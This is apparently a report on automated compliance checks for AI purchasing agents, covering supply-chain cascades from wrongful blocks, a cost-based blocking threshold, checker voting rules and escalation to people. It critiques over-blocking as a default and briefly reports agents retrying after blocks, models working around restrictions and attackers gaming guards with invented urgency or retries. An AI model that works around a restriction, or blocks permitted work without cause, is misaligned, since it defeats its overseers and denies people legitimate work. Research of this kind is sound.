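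In the year after a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth, which averaged about 10%, was 2 to 3 percentage points lower. This effect is large given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' production costs. The customers' sales did not rebound later, which suggests that they lost the sales rather than postponed them. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

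The effect appeared only if the supplier made something hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by whether the supplier's industry makes differentiated products, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds. By each measure, customers of easily replaced suppliers showed no significant loss. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, but only when the damaged supplier was hard to replace. This suggests that if the compliance layer blocks a seller of standard bolts, it will rarely start a cascade, even if the block is a mistake.

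Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan further along the supply chain. Their data came from a credit-reporting agency and covered about half of all Japanese firms, including many small ones. They compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the supply network.

| Firm's link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth |
|---|---|
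| Bought from a firm there | 3.8 percentage points |
| Bought from a customer of a firm there | 2.8 points |
| Sold to a firm there | 3.1 points |
| Sold to a supplier of a firm there | 2.1 points |

The shortage affected the customers of direct customers only about a quarter less than it affected the direct customers themselves. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the more distant firms in the comparison group probably suffered a little too. Using a model fitted to these data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without links between firms inside and outside the disaster area.

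The two studies differ on how easily firms can replace a missing input. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which replacement is very hard, while Carvalho and colleagues find that one supplier's product can partly replace another's. Elliott and Jackson attribute the difference to time, because Barrot and Sauvagnat used quarterly American data and Carvalho and colleagues followed Japanese firms over a year, long enough for some to find new suppliers.

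A typical wrongful block should do far less damage than a typical disaster, so disasters are an imperfect guide to its effects. A flood stops a supplier's production for everyone, but a block by one buyer leaves the supplier free to sell to its other customers, so the cascade can spread only through the buyer that blocked it. A block also destroys no machinery, and a person with the right authority could lift it in minutes.

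But a block can also last longer than the disruption from a hurricane. After a hurricane, the supplier knows its factory is damaged and has every reason to repair it. A mistaken name match stays in the system until someone finds it, and the supplier may not know it exists. The disaster studies can show how much a buyer suffers when a particular supplier becomes unavailable and how far the damage spreads, but not how often blocks have this effect or how long they last.

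More ordinary losses of suppliers seem to have a smaller but lasting cost. Using Belgian data, Baqaee and co-authors estimate that a firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises by about 0.3% for every 1% of its suppliers that it loses. A compliance layer that wrongly excluded 5% of a factory's suppliers might therefore raise its marginal cost by about 1.5%, even if production never stopped. This is a rough estimate, because the excluded suppliers may matter more or less to the factory than those in the Belgian data.

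### The Nexperia chip shortage

In October 2025, carmakers lost access to Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Its chips go into cars' electronic control units. Nexperia's factories were intact, so the case resembles a compliance block more closely than an earthquake does. Governments, not compliance software, deliberately cut off the supply. The case therefore can't show how often automated checks err, but it illustrates well how losing one supplier disrupts other companies.

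According to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), the US Department of Commerce put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, citing a risk that goods would reach China's military. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on this list. At the end of September 2025, the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia.

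On 30 September the Dutch economics minister took powers to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives serious governance shortcomings as the reason. The American rule probably affected the timing. According to van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025), the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia.

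The American rule came with a 60-day grace period and the Dutch order let normal production continue, so neither stopped chip shipments. China's Ministry of Commerce stopped them on 4 October. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reports that the ministry restricted exports of certain components that Nexperia and its subcontractors made in China. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

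Other companies made the same types of chip, and some already supplied carmakers. But the European carmakers' association, ACEA, expected that approving new suppliers for specific components and building up production would take several months. It estimated that stocks would last only a few weeks, according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*. As in the valve example, stocks would run out before the replacements arrived.

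Honda was among the carmakers hit hardest. It reports that its North American factories built 53,646 vehicles in November 2025, 61% fewer than a year earlier. Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers’ Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025) attributes the whole 33.7% fall in Honda's worldwide production to the chip shortage, which is probably too simple. North America accounted for three-quarters of the fall, and most of the rest came from Asia, where Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) also mentions a slump in demand.

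Honda expected the shortage to reduce its operating profit by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, and its North American sales by roughly 110,000 vehicles, according to SemiMedia. That is about $9,000 of profit per lost sale, much less than the price of a new car. As in this example, a factory's own loss is smaller than the value of its stalled output.

The shortage also outlasted the block. China dropped its export restrictions at the start of November, as Just Auto's *Honda to pause Japan, China production* notes. Six weeks later, Honda still planned to stop three joint-venture plants in China for five days and two plants in Japan for two days, according to Jiji Press' *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025). One reason may be that the dispute had split the supplier. According to Wingtech, Nexperia's Dutch operation stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs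 that chips are made from, to its Chinese operation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported Wingtech's account in *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

### One rule, thousands of new verdicts

The American rule that covered Nexperia is called the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) explains that the rule automatically applies the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule does not add these companies' names to the list.

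The rule combines the stakes of listed firms, so if one owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor is covered even though neither firm controls it. Ownership can also pass through a chain. Suppose a listed firm owns 60% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. Software that multiplied the two shares would get 30% and wrongly clear company B. Because company A is itself restricted, its 50% stake is enough to restrict company B too.

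A compliance layer that only matches names would miss all these companies, but one with ownership data would start blocking them as soon as the rule took effect. Suppose 400 exporters use the same ownership database, and each sells to ten companies that the rule newly covers. On the day the rule takes effect, 4,000 verdicts switch from allow to block, although none of the companies has done anything new. If a listed firm has cut its stake in one of them from 51% to 49% but the database still shows the old figure, every exporter that sells to that company wrongly blocks it.

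These numbers are invented, and the bureau gives no count of the companies covered. It estimates that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. The rule probably covers far more companies than that, because many may never buy controlled American goods, and some exporters would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence.

Firms could also apply the rule too widely. The Entity List restricts exports to a listed company, not purchases from it. A selling agent therefore needs the check, but a purchasing agent that refused to buy a valve from a listed company would usually be overcomplying. A firm that runs both kinds of agent through one compliance layer could easily make this mistake.

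The rule's start date is another source of error. The bureau suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, but it became public on 5 November 2026, only five days before the rule was due to return. A firm that had programmed the original date into its compliance layer and missed the announcement would have started blocking affiliates on 10 November under a rule that was not in force. Those blocks would have been wrongful unless another restriction applied.

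### When many buyers share one check

A supplier wrongly blocked by one buyer can usually still sell to others, unless they use the same list, software vendor or AI model and so make the same mistake. Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture".

Suppose 100 buyers each screen the same 1,000 innocent suppliers, and every check wrongly blocks 2% of them. Sharing one check instead of using separate ones doesn't change the average number of wrongful blocks, but it changes which suppliers are blocked.

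| | 100 separate checks with independent errors | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Suppliers that lose at least one buyer | about 867 | 20 |
| Suppliers that lose all 100 buyers | 0 | 20 |

With separate checks, most suppliers lose a buyer or two, and probably none loses as many as ten. With a shared check, 980 suppliers lose no buyers and 20 lose all their buyers. The shared check affects fewer suppliers, but it does more harm overall if harm grows faster than the number of lost buyers. That seems likely, since a firm that could survive losing two customers may close after losing a hundred.

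Buyers face a similar risk. Suppose the machine factory has two approved suppliers for its valve, and each has a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. If both suppliers are from the same country and one faulty country rule would block them together, the chance is 2%, or 50 times as high. The second supplier then provides no backup against a wrongful block.

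The damage is greatest if every buyer blocks the only maker of a part. The supplier can still make valves but can't sell them, so its customers are affected as if its factory had burned down. In Elliott and Jackson's terms, this is a shock to an entire industry, which can raise the short-run loss to its upper bound.

How closely buyers' errors match depends on what the buyers share. If an official list contains a wrong entry, everyone who uses the list makes the same mistake. If the list is right but a supplier's name resembles a listed one, the buyers' matching methods may disagree, as edit distance and Jaro-Winkler did over Haven Banking. Buyers that also use the same vendor and threshold won't disagree in this way. Different AI models may still make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

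Some correlation between buyers' decisions is desirable. If a supplier is under sanctions, every buyer should refuse it, and if buyers used different checks, it could look for the weakest one. A shared check may also be more accurate, because its vendor can learn from many firms' corrections. If it wrongly blocked only 0.2% of innocent suppliers instead of 2%, two of the 1,000 would lose their market. Whether that is better than 867 small losses depends on how easily those two could get the error corrected.

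The evidence that shared checks shut out real suppliers is still weak. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly purchasing agents' errors overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed found modest overlap, but their study is only loosely comparable because its seven safeguards all protected the same model rather than the systems of different firms. TransUnion's false alerts are closer to the valve case, though we can't tell whether the businesses that received them acted alike, because there is evidence of only one refusal.

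A fairly simple way to test directly whether wrongful blocks at different firms share a cause would be to send the same list of innocent suppliers through several firms' compliance layers and count how many suppliers every layer refused. If five layers each wrongly blocked 2% of suppliers and their errors were independent, the chance of all five refusing a given supplier would be about three in a billion. Even a handful of suppliers refused by all five, out of 1,000, would be strong evidence of a shared cause. Researchers would then have to find out whether the cause was the list used for screening, the matching software or the model, because a different owner would have to correct each one.

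## Weighing a wrongful block against a missed violation

When a compliance check is inconclusive, whether blocking is the safer choice depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm each mistake would do. Designers of compliance layers often treat blocking as the safe choice. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, defends blocking because missed fraud costs far more than blocked legitimate payments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) classes a missed danger as catastrophic and a false alarm as an annoyance. The second label is fair in that study because a false alarm only sends the action to a person, but a hard block can stop a factory or leave a hospital without supplies.

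### The argument for blocking when in doubt

The argument has three premises:

1. A blocked action leaves the world as it was.
2. That state is acceptable.
3. A firm can undo a wrongful block, but it can't undo a missed violation.

If all three are true, the layer should block in doubtful cases. This is right for many actions. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer database, and the layer can't determine whether anyone asked for that. Blocking the deletion keeps the data and leaves nobody worse off, and the agent can still delete the database tomorrow.

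A hospital's oxygen order is a harder case. Suppose the hospital's agent places the order at 11 a.m. on a Sunday, delivery takes 24 hours, and the tank will be empty at noon on Monday. The compliance layer blocks the order because of a mistaken name match. A compliance officer releases it at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the oxygen arrives on Tuesday, 21 hours after the tank runs out. The block makes the hospital's situation worse because patients keep using oxygen while the order is on hold.

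The agent may also keep going after it is blocked. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, blocked agents continue until they run out of retries. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its models worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact.

If the hospital's staff know that the agent's order was blocked, they can phone another supplier, as they did before they had an agent. A defender of blocking can then argue that the hospital is no worse off than if the agent had never placed the order. But there may be nobody reading the agent's log on a Sunday, and a hospital that has handed its ordering to software may no longer have anyone who checks the tank by hand.

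The oxygen order also shows why leaving things as they are may not be acceptable. People usually give an agent a task because they want something to change, and here the tank is running out. The defender's best answer is that few orders are this urgent, since most of what a firm buys can wait a day, and that a hospital can list the exceptions in advance. That seems correct, and it supports blocking by default with a list of exceptions. But the list is hard to write. It would include oxygen but probably not the food factory's $40 valve, because nothing about a cheap part suggests that a packing line depends on it.

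The case for blocking is much stronger when a payment is irreversible. If an agent sends $200,000 by instant transfer to a criminal's account, the money may be gone within minutes. If the compliance layer wrongly blocks a transfer, the firm can usually send it the next morning. But if the transfer is a deposit on a warehouse, due by midnight, the firm loses the warehouse and can't get it back by lifting the block in the morning. Some missed violations are also easy to reverse. If an agent places an order that exceeds its spending limit, a manager may be able to cancel it an hour later. Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the action and its deadline, so a firm can't assume that a wrongful block is always reversible.

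The defender can still point out that the firm controls its own block, while recovering a payment requires the cooperation of a recipient who may be a thief. A block may also be easier to notice than a missed violation. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, make this argument about software development, where enforced checks turn many silent failures into visible stalls. Their system stops with a record of which checks blocked the work and why, and a person decides what to do. But if a purchasing agent responds to a block by moving on to the next supplier, there is no stall for anyone to notice.

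The argument is weakest when the layer goes offline and blocks every order, because the outage is not evidence against any of them. The probability that a given order is forbidden is still the base rate, which may be tiny. The best reply is that an attacker might crash the layer to get a forbidden payment through, which would make orders that arrive during an outage more suspicious than usual. This is a good reason to hold large payments until the layer recovers. It is a weaker reason to block everything, since an attacker could then cut off a hospital's deliveries by crashing the layer.

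Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still be too broad. Comparing names almost always leaves a little doubt, so the rule "when in doubt, block" needs a threshold for how much doubt justifies a block.

### The two-way rule

Let *p* be the probability that the action is a violation, given everything the layer knows about it. Let *L* be the loss if the layer lets a violation through, and *B* the loss if it blocks a permitted action. Letting the action through costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

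*p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a missed violation costs $1 million and a wrongful block costs $50,000, the threshold is 50,000/1,050,000, or about 5%. If the wrongful block costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 83%. The table applies the rule to four cases with invented numbers.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *B* | Threshold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
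| Valve that ten other firms sell | 1% | $1 million | $100 | 0.01% | Block |
| Valve for a stopped packing line | 1% | $1 million | $50,000 | 4.8% | Allow |
| Oxygen for a hospital | 1% | $1 million | $5 million | 83% | Allow |
| Transfer to a new account, due next week | 5% | $200,000 | $500 | 0.25% | Block |

The two valve orders are equally suspicious, and only the cost of being wrong separates them.

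For a typical flagged action, *p* is the check's precision. Low precision alone doesn't show that a layer blocks too much. In the earlier example of one million payments, blocking on every alert meant about 105 wrongful blocks for each violation stopped. With *L* at $1 million, blocking is still worthwhile if each wrongful block costs less than about $9,500.

The rule also applies during an outage. If one order in 100,000 is forbidden and *L* is $1 million, letting an unchecked order through costs $10 on average. Blocking an order may cost less than that in the first few minutes, when the delay costs almost nothing, but more by the afternoon.

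*L* should be the harm from the violation minus any good the action would have done. Oxygen from a sanctioned supplier still keeps patients alive, so blocking that order does some harm even when the layer correctly flags the supplier as sanctioned.

### Whose losses count

A firm that counts only its own losses will usually set *B* too low, especially when a cascade is possible. Suppose a missing part would cost the factory $50,000 and its customers another $4.95 million. If the factory counts only its own loss, it blocks any order that is more than about 5% likely to be a violation. Including the customers' losses raises the threshold to 83%, so the factory would allow an order with a 20% chance of being a violation instead of blocking it.

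*Governing What You Cannot Observe* counts only the fee that the firm forgoes as the cost of a wrongly blocked payment. If the payment is $10,000, the fee is $100, and fraud would lose the whole amount, the threshold is about 1%. If the block also costs the sender and the recipient $900 in late charges and lost business, *B* rises to $1,000 and the threshold to about 9%.

If the layer refuses one valve seller and the agent buys from another, the second seller gains roughly what the first one loses. Adding the first seller's whole loss to *B* would therefore exaggerate the damage to the economy, though the refusal may still be unfair to that seller. The loss matters more if no rival can make the part, or if so many buyers refuse the seller that it closes.

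To be consistent, a firm also has to count other people's losses in *L*. A payment to an armed group harms the group's victims far more than it harms the firm that sent the money. If the firm understated both losses by the same proportion, the threshold wouldn't change. But penalties make the firm pay for some of the public harm from missed violations, while it rarely pays anything for its wrongful blocks. The calculation is therefore likely to favour too much blocking.

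### What a stricter setting buys

Firms rarely set *p* directly. They choose how strict a guard should be and must accept the resulting errors. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) give figures for this choice in *AgentPolicyForge*. They trained a language model to compare an agent's tool calls with written policies, such as a limit on transfers, and to respond with one of five levels, which were pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. In the main test set, half of the 1,070 tasks involved a violation. The violation always involved a tool the agent was allowed to use, so the guard had to check details such as the amount or the owner of a record.

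| Levels that stop the action | Violating tasks let through | Compliant tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block only | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Verify, modify and block | 3.0% | 12.5% |

The stricter setting stops about five percentage points more of the violations and wrongly blocks about five points more of the permitted tasks. In the test, these two effects involved similar numbers of tasks only because half of the tasks were violations. If 100 of a firm's 10,000 tasks were forbidden, the stricter setting would stop about five more of them and block about 500 more permitted ones. It would be worth choosing only if a missed violation did at least 95 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

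Shang and colleagues make the same assumption when they judge progress. They subtract the rise in the rate of blocked compliant tasks from the fall in the rate of missed violations, giving the two equal weight. That suits a firm where half of all tasks are forbidden and the two errors do equal harm, or one where 1% are forbidden and a missed violation does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The error rates may also not carry over to a real purchasing system, because the test used synthetic policies and the guard could judge each violation from a single tool call.

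### When several checkers disagree

A layer with several checkers also needs a rule for when they disagree. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for single agents and groups of agents, applies the most restrictive verdict. A block overrides a request for confirmation, which overrides a request that the agent reconsider, and an action passes freely only if no checker objects. This rule is predictable and needs no further model to settle disputes, but one mistaken checker can stop a permitted action.

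Prifti and colleagues simulated other rules, with 25,000 trials for each setting. Three checkers judged a task and each answered "pass", "warn" or "blocker". The rules differed in how many approvals a task needed, so "any" means that one approval was enough. These are the results for checkers that were right only half the time, the worst case in the simulation:

| Approvals needed | Good tasks refused | Bad tasks approved |
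|---|---|---|
| All three (unanimous) | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Quorum of 67% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Majority | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| Any one | 52.5% | 10.5% |

The quorum gives the same result as unanimity because 67% of three checkers rounds up to all three. The two rules differ only in larger groups.

Even the most lenient rule refused more than half of the good tasks, mostly because a "blocker" verdict stops a task no matter how many other checkers approve it. Changing the number of required approvals therefore does little to compensate for checkers that issue too many "blocker" verdicts.

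Under the two-way rule, requiring unanimity is hard to justify when the checkers are this poor. Compared with "any", it cuts approvals of bad tasks by 8.9 percentage points but raises refusals of good tasks by 35.1 points. If one task in 100 is bad, unanimity is worthwhile only if a missed violation costs more than about 390 times as much as a wrongful block. With *L* at $1 million, *B* would have to be below about $2,600.

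Unanimity also protects less when the checkers share a blind spot. Suppose each of *K* checkers misses a violation with probability *m*, and a share *ρ* of cases are ones where they all succeed or fail together. According to Prifti and colleagues, the chance that all of them miss it is

*m*ᴷ + *ρ*(*m* − *m*ᴷ).

If three checkers each miss 20% of violations and their misses are independent, all three miss the same violation 0.8% of the time. This rises to 6.6% if the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0.3, and to 20%, the same as a single checker, if they always fail together.

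The researchers also added faulty checkers to a group of five. When one or two checkers approved everything, the unanimity rule still let through fewer than 1% of bad tasks. A single checker that always answered "blocker" stopped every good task under all four rules. A broken sanctions filter could similarly block every legitimate purchase a purchasing agent tried to make, even if the other four checks approved it.

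### Objections to the rule

**A firm can weigh the two harms when a violation is uncertain, but not when it is known.** It can't pay a sanctioned party and defend itself by showing that the deal was worth more than the fine. If the layer has matched a supplier's registration number to the sanctions list, *p* is close to 1 and the size of *B* shouldn't matter. But most flagged orders are uncertain, and a law against dealing with one firm doesn't require a buyer to refuse every firm with a similar name. OFAC, in the guidance described earlier, advises against blocking on an inexact match before discussing it.

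The objection does show that the threshold needs a ceiling. With a threshold of 83%, the hospital's layer would release an order with an estimated 80% chance of being illegal, and the hospital would have trouble explaining that to a regulator. The hospital should instead buy from someone else, apply for permission or have a person review the order. The formula leaves these options out because it compares only blocking the order with releasing it.

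**Nobody knows *p* or *L*.** Guards produce scores, and a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of a violation. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) compared authorised and unauthorised actions in 24 matched cases. Changing only where the agent got a piece of information it needed left the action authorised, but across a range of moderate thresholds it flipped the verdict in at least 14 cases with one scoring model and 15 with another. Any threshold that cleared the harmless actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

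Estimates of *L* can be just as poor. With *B* at $50,000, the threshold is 33% if *L* is $100,000 and 0.5% if *L* is $10 million. An order with a 2% chance of being a violation passes under the lower estimate of *L* but is blocked under the higher one.

Rough estimates are enough for many decisions. If *p* is somewhere between 1% and 30% and the threshold is 0.01%, blocking is cheaper across that whole range. If the threshold is 5%, the firm can't decide yet, and better information about the supplier is worth paying for. The rule "when in doubt, block" also depends on guesses about *p* and *L*, since it assumes that *L* is always far larger than *B*, but the formula at least lets an auditor see those guesses.

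**Rare disasters dominate the average.** Suppose 999 of every 1,000 missed violations cost $10,000 and one costs $1 billion. The average loss is about $1.01 million, but a firm with 200 past cases has an 82% chance of never having seen a $1 billion loss. If the firm uses its own records to set *L* at $10,000, and *B* is $50,000, its threshold for blocking is 83%, instead of the 4.7% it would get from the true average.

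*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) deals with this by adding a second test. An agent may act only if the expected loss is within a fixed limit and no greater than the cost of abstaining, and the probability of a loss above the limit is small enough. In the example, a firm might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of the billion-dollar loss. It would then block any order with more than a 0.1% chance of being a violation, well below the 4.7% threshold based on averages.

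A second test of this kind is sensible for someone who must avoid even one disaster. But it limits only the risk of acting, and the hospital's disaster comes from blocking an order. If the hospital adds a matching limit on the risk of blocking, some orders will fail both tests, and the rule doesn't specify what to do with those.

If urgent orders get through more easily, an attacker will describe a fraudulent order as urgent. An invented story about dying patients could raise the threshold from 5% to 83%. The layer should therefore take *B* from information that the person asking can't change, such as a reading from the hospital's oxygen tank. Retries also help an attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

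Fixed rules have the same weakness, since anyone who learns of a $10,000 limit can place orders for $9,999. Retraining a guard on new attacks may help a little. Shang and colleagues let the simulated attacker develop new strategies between training rounds. In the main test, the resulting guard blocked 15 attacks that a guard trained with a fixed set of strategies did not. The other guard had flagged 13 of those 15 for verification, so most of the gain came from stricter verdicts on attacks that both guards flagged. The advantage disappeared when "verify" also counted as a block.

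### When a fixed rule is better

A firm can use the formula in advance to set a threshold for each class of action, such as repeat orders from existing suppliers, first orders from new ones and payments to new bank accounts. The layer then applies that threshold instead of estimating *p*, *L* and *B* for every order, and the firm can revise it as it learns how often the blocks were wrong. This should work well for spending limits, fraud checks and supplier vetting, where the firm sees many similar cases and can survive a mistake in any one of them.

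A fixed block is better when the law is clear and the identification is nearly certain, or when a single missed violation could destroy the firm. It is also better when the person asking controls most of the evidence, because a calculation based on an attacker's claims is unreliable.

The same reasoning supports fixed rules against hard blocks. A hospital could decide that automated checks may flag an oxygen order from a supplier it has already vetted, but may not make the final decision to refuse it. Any alert would have to go to the duty manager, who knows how much oxygen is left and would make that decision.

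### What YouTube and Meta chose

In two well-documented cases, companies deliberately changed their content moderation thresholds in opposite directions. Those thresholds governed the removal of videos and posts, not the blocking of orders or payments.

YouTube's software normally flagged suspicious videos for human reviewers, but in 2020 the pandemic kept many reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between removing only what the remaining staff could check and letting the software remove more, including some permitted videos. YouTube chose to remove more. It took down 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, compared with 6.1 million in the first, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Removals for suspected violent extremism or possible harm to children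 more than tripled because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those areas.

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. The reinstated videos were only 1.4% of all removals, but fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, so the true share of mistakes could be far higher. YouTube did not publish an estimate of the harm the extra removals prevented, so it is impossible to tell whether that benefit outweighed the harm of the wrongful removals.

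YouTube also made each mistake less harmful. It stopped issuing strikes for videos that no human had reviewed, unless it was very confident of a violation. Strikes can eventually lead to a creator losing the whole channel, so this change lowered *B* at the same time as YouTube lowered the threshold. A firm could similarly make sure that an automated block stops one order without marking the supplier as untrustworthy in every later check.

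The arrangement was temporary, and by September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Appeals continued, and Google's *Transparency Report* lists 482,453 appealed videos for a later quarter. Human reviewers decided each appeal.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook and Instagram would require much more confidence before their filters removed a post. He called this a tradeoff that would let more bad content through. The filters would still search for illegal content and severe violations. For milder violations, Meta would mostly wait for a user to report the post.

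According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. It then switched off some systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

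Worldwide precision looks less impressive. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. A company that made 85 correct removals and 15 wrong ones, then cut the wrong ones by about 75% to four, should see its precision rise to more than 95%. Meta's 75% cut applied only to the United States, which may explain much of the difference. Meta was also removing less overall, and if correct removals fall along with wrong ones, precision improves less than it would if only the wrong ones fell. By mid-2026 precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

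Harmful content stayed at about the same level in most categories. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table shows its prevalence, which is Meta's estimate of how common such content is among what people see. The late 2025 figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
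|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the labelling changed, so the first and last figures aren't directly comparable. The higher thresholds probably caused part of the rise, though nobody outside Meta can tell how much. Meta blamed them for some of the first-quarter increase and for a further increase in the second quarter, after which it took steps to limit the damage. This admission is more credible because Meta has an interest in making the policy look successful.

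The digital-rights organisation SMEX suspects that the small early increases concealed larger ones, because filters that act on fewer posts also detect fewer violations. But Meta estimates prevalence from samples that reviewers label, not from what its filters catch, so weaker filters shouldn't hide violations from the estimate. The labels do depend on Meta's own definitions and training, and the jump in the third quarter shows how much these matter.

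Both companies tolerated more mistakes where they thought the harm was worse. YouTube accepted the least accuracy on extremism and child safety, and Meta kept searching automatically for severe violations while it relaxed the rest. This matches the formula, in which a larger *L* gives a lower threshold.

Meta's approach to milder violations would be harder to copy in a compliance layer. Users can report a post that the filter misses, which limits the damage from a high threshold. Few people see a payment to a sanctioned supplier, and the supplier won't report it. A firm that raised its threshold would have to look for missed violations itself, for instance by having someone investigate a random sample of the orders that the layer let through.

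## When to send a borderline case to a person

Escalation means holding an action until a person or a stronger check decides. It is often better than guessing, because a few minutes spent checking a supplier's registration papers may show whether a name match is real. But reviewers are slow, few and easily tired, so a compliance layer that escalates too much causes long delays and careless approvals.

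### The three-way rule

The three-way rule adds the cost of a review, *r*, to the earlier *p* (the probability of a violation), *L* (the loss from missing one) and *B* (the loss from a wrongful block). If the reviewer is always right, the average cost of each choice is:

- allow: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- escalate: *r*

Escalation is cheapest when *r* is below both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that

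*r*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*B*.

The layer should allow the action below this range and block it above. If reviews are so expensive that the range is empty, the layer uses only the two-way threshold.

The idea comes from Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. This is called the reject option, where "reject" means handing over the case, not refusing the order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which the system hands over a case if *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This is the rule above when either mistake costs 1 and a review costs *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether *p* is below 20%, above 80% or in between.

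*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For a purchasing agent, the estimates matter most near either end of the range in which a case goes to a person, because a small error there can change the decision.

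### Why the rule escalates almost everything

A review usually costs little compared with either mistake. The table reuses the four invented cases from the two-way rule and adds the option of a $30 review.

| Case | Average cost of allowing | Average cost of blocking | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve that ten other firms sell | $10,000 | $99 | $30 |
| Valve for a stopped packing line | $10,000 | $49,500 | $30 |
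| Oxygen for a hospital | $10,000 | $4.95 million | $30 |
| Transfer to a new account, due next week | $10,000 | $475 | $30 |

If the review takes no time, all four should go to a person, and so should many orders that no check has flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 purchase orders, the check let 9,712 through, including 10 violations. If a missed violation costs $1 million, allowing one of these orders costs about $1,030 on average. Reviewing all 9,712 would cost about $291,000 and prevent $10 million of losses. If a wrongful block costs $5,000, the 288 flagged orders should go to review as well. At 15 minutes each, the 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

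PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back* reports on a survey of 150 US finance executives, 85 of them at firms that don't use AI to detect payment fraud. Among those firms, 74% hesitate to automate fraud reviews without human approval. PYMNTS's *89% of Firms Without AI Fraud Tools Fear False Positives* (2026) reports that 89% of them also fear the software would flag legitimate payments.

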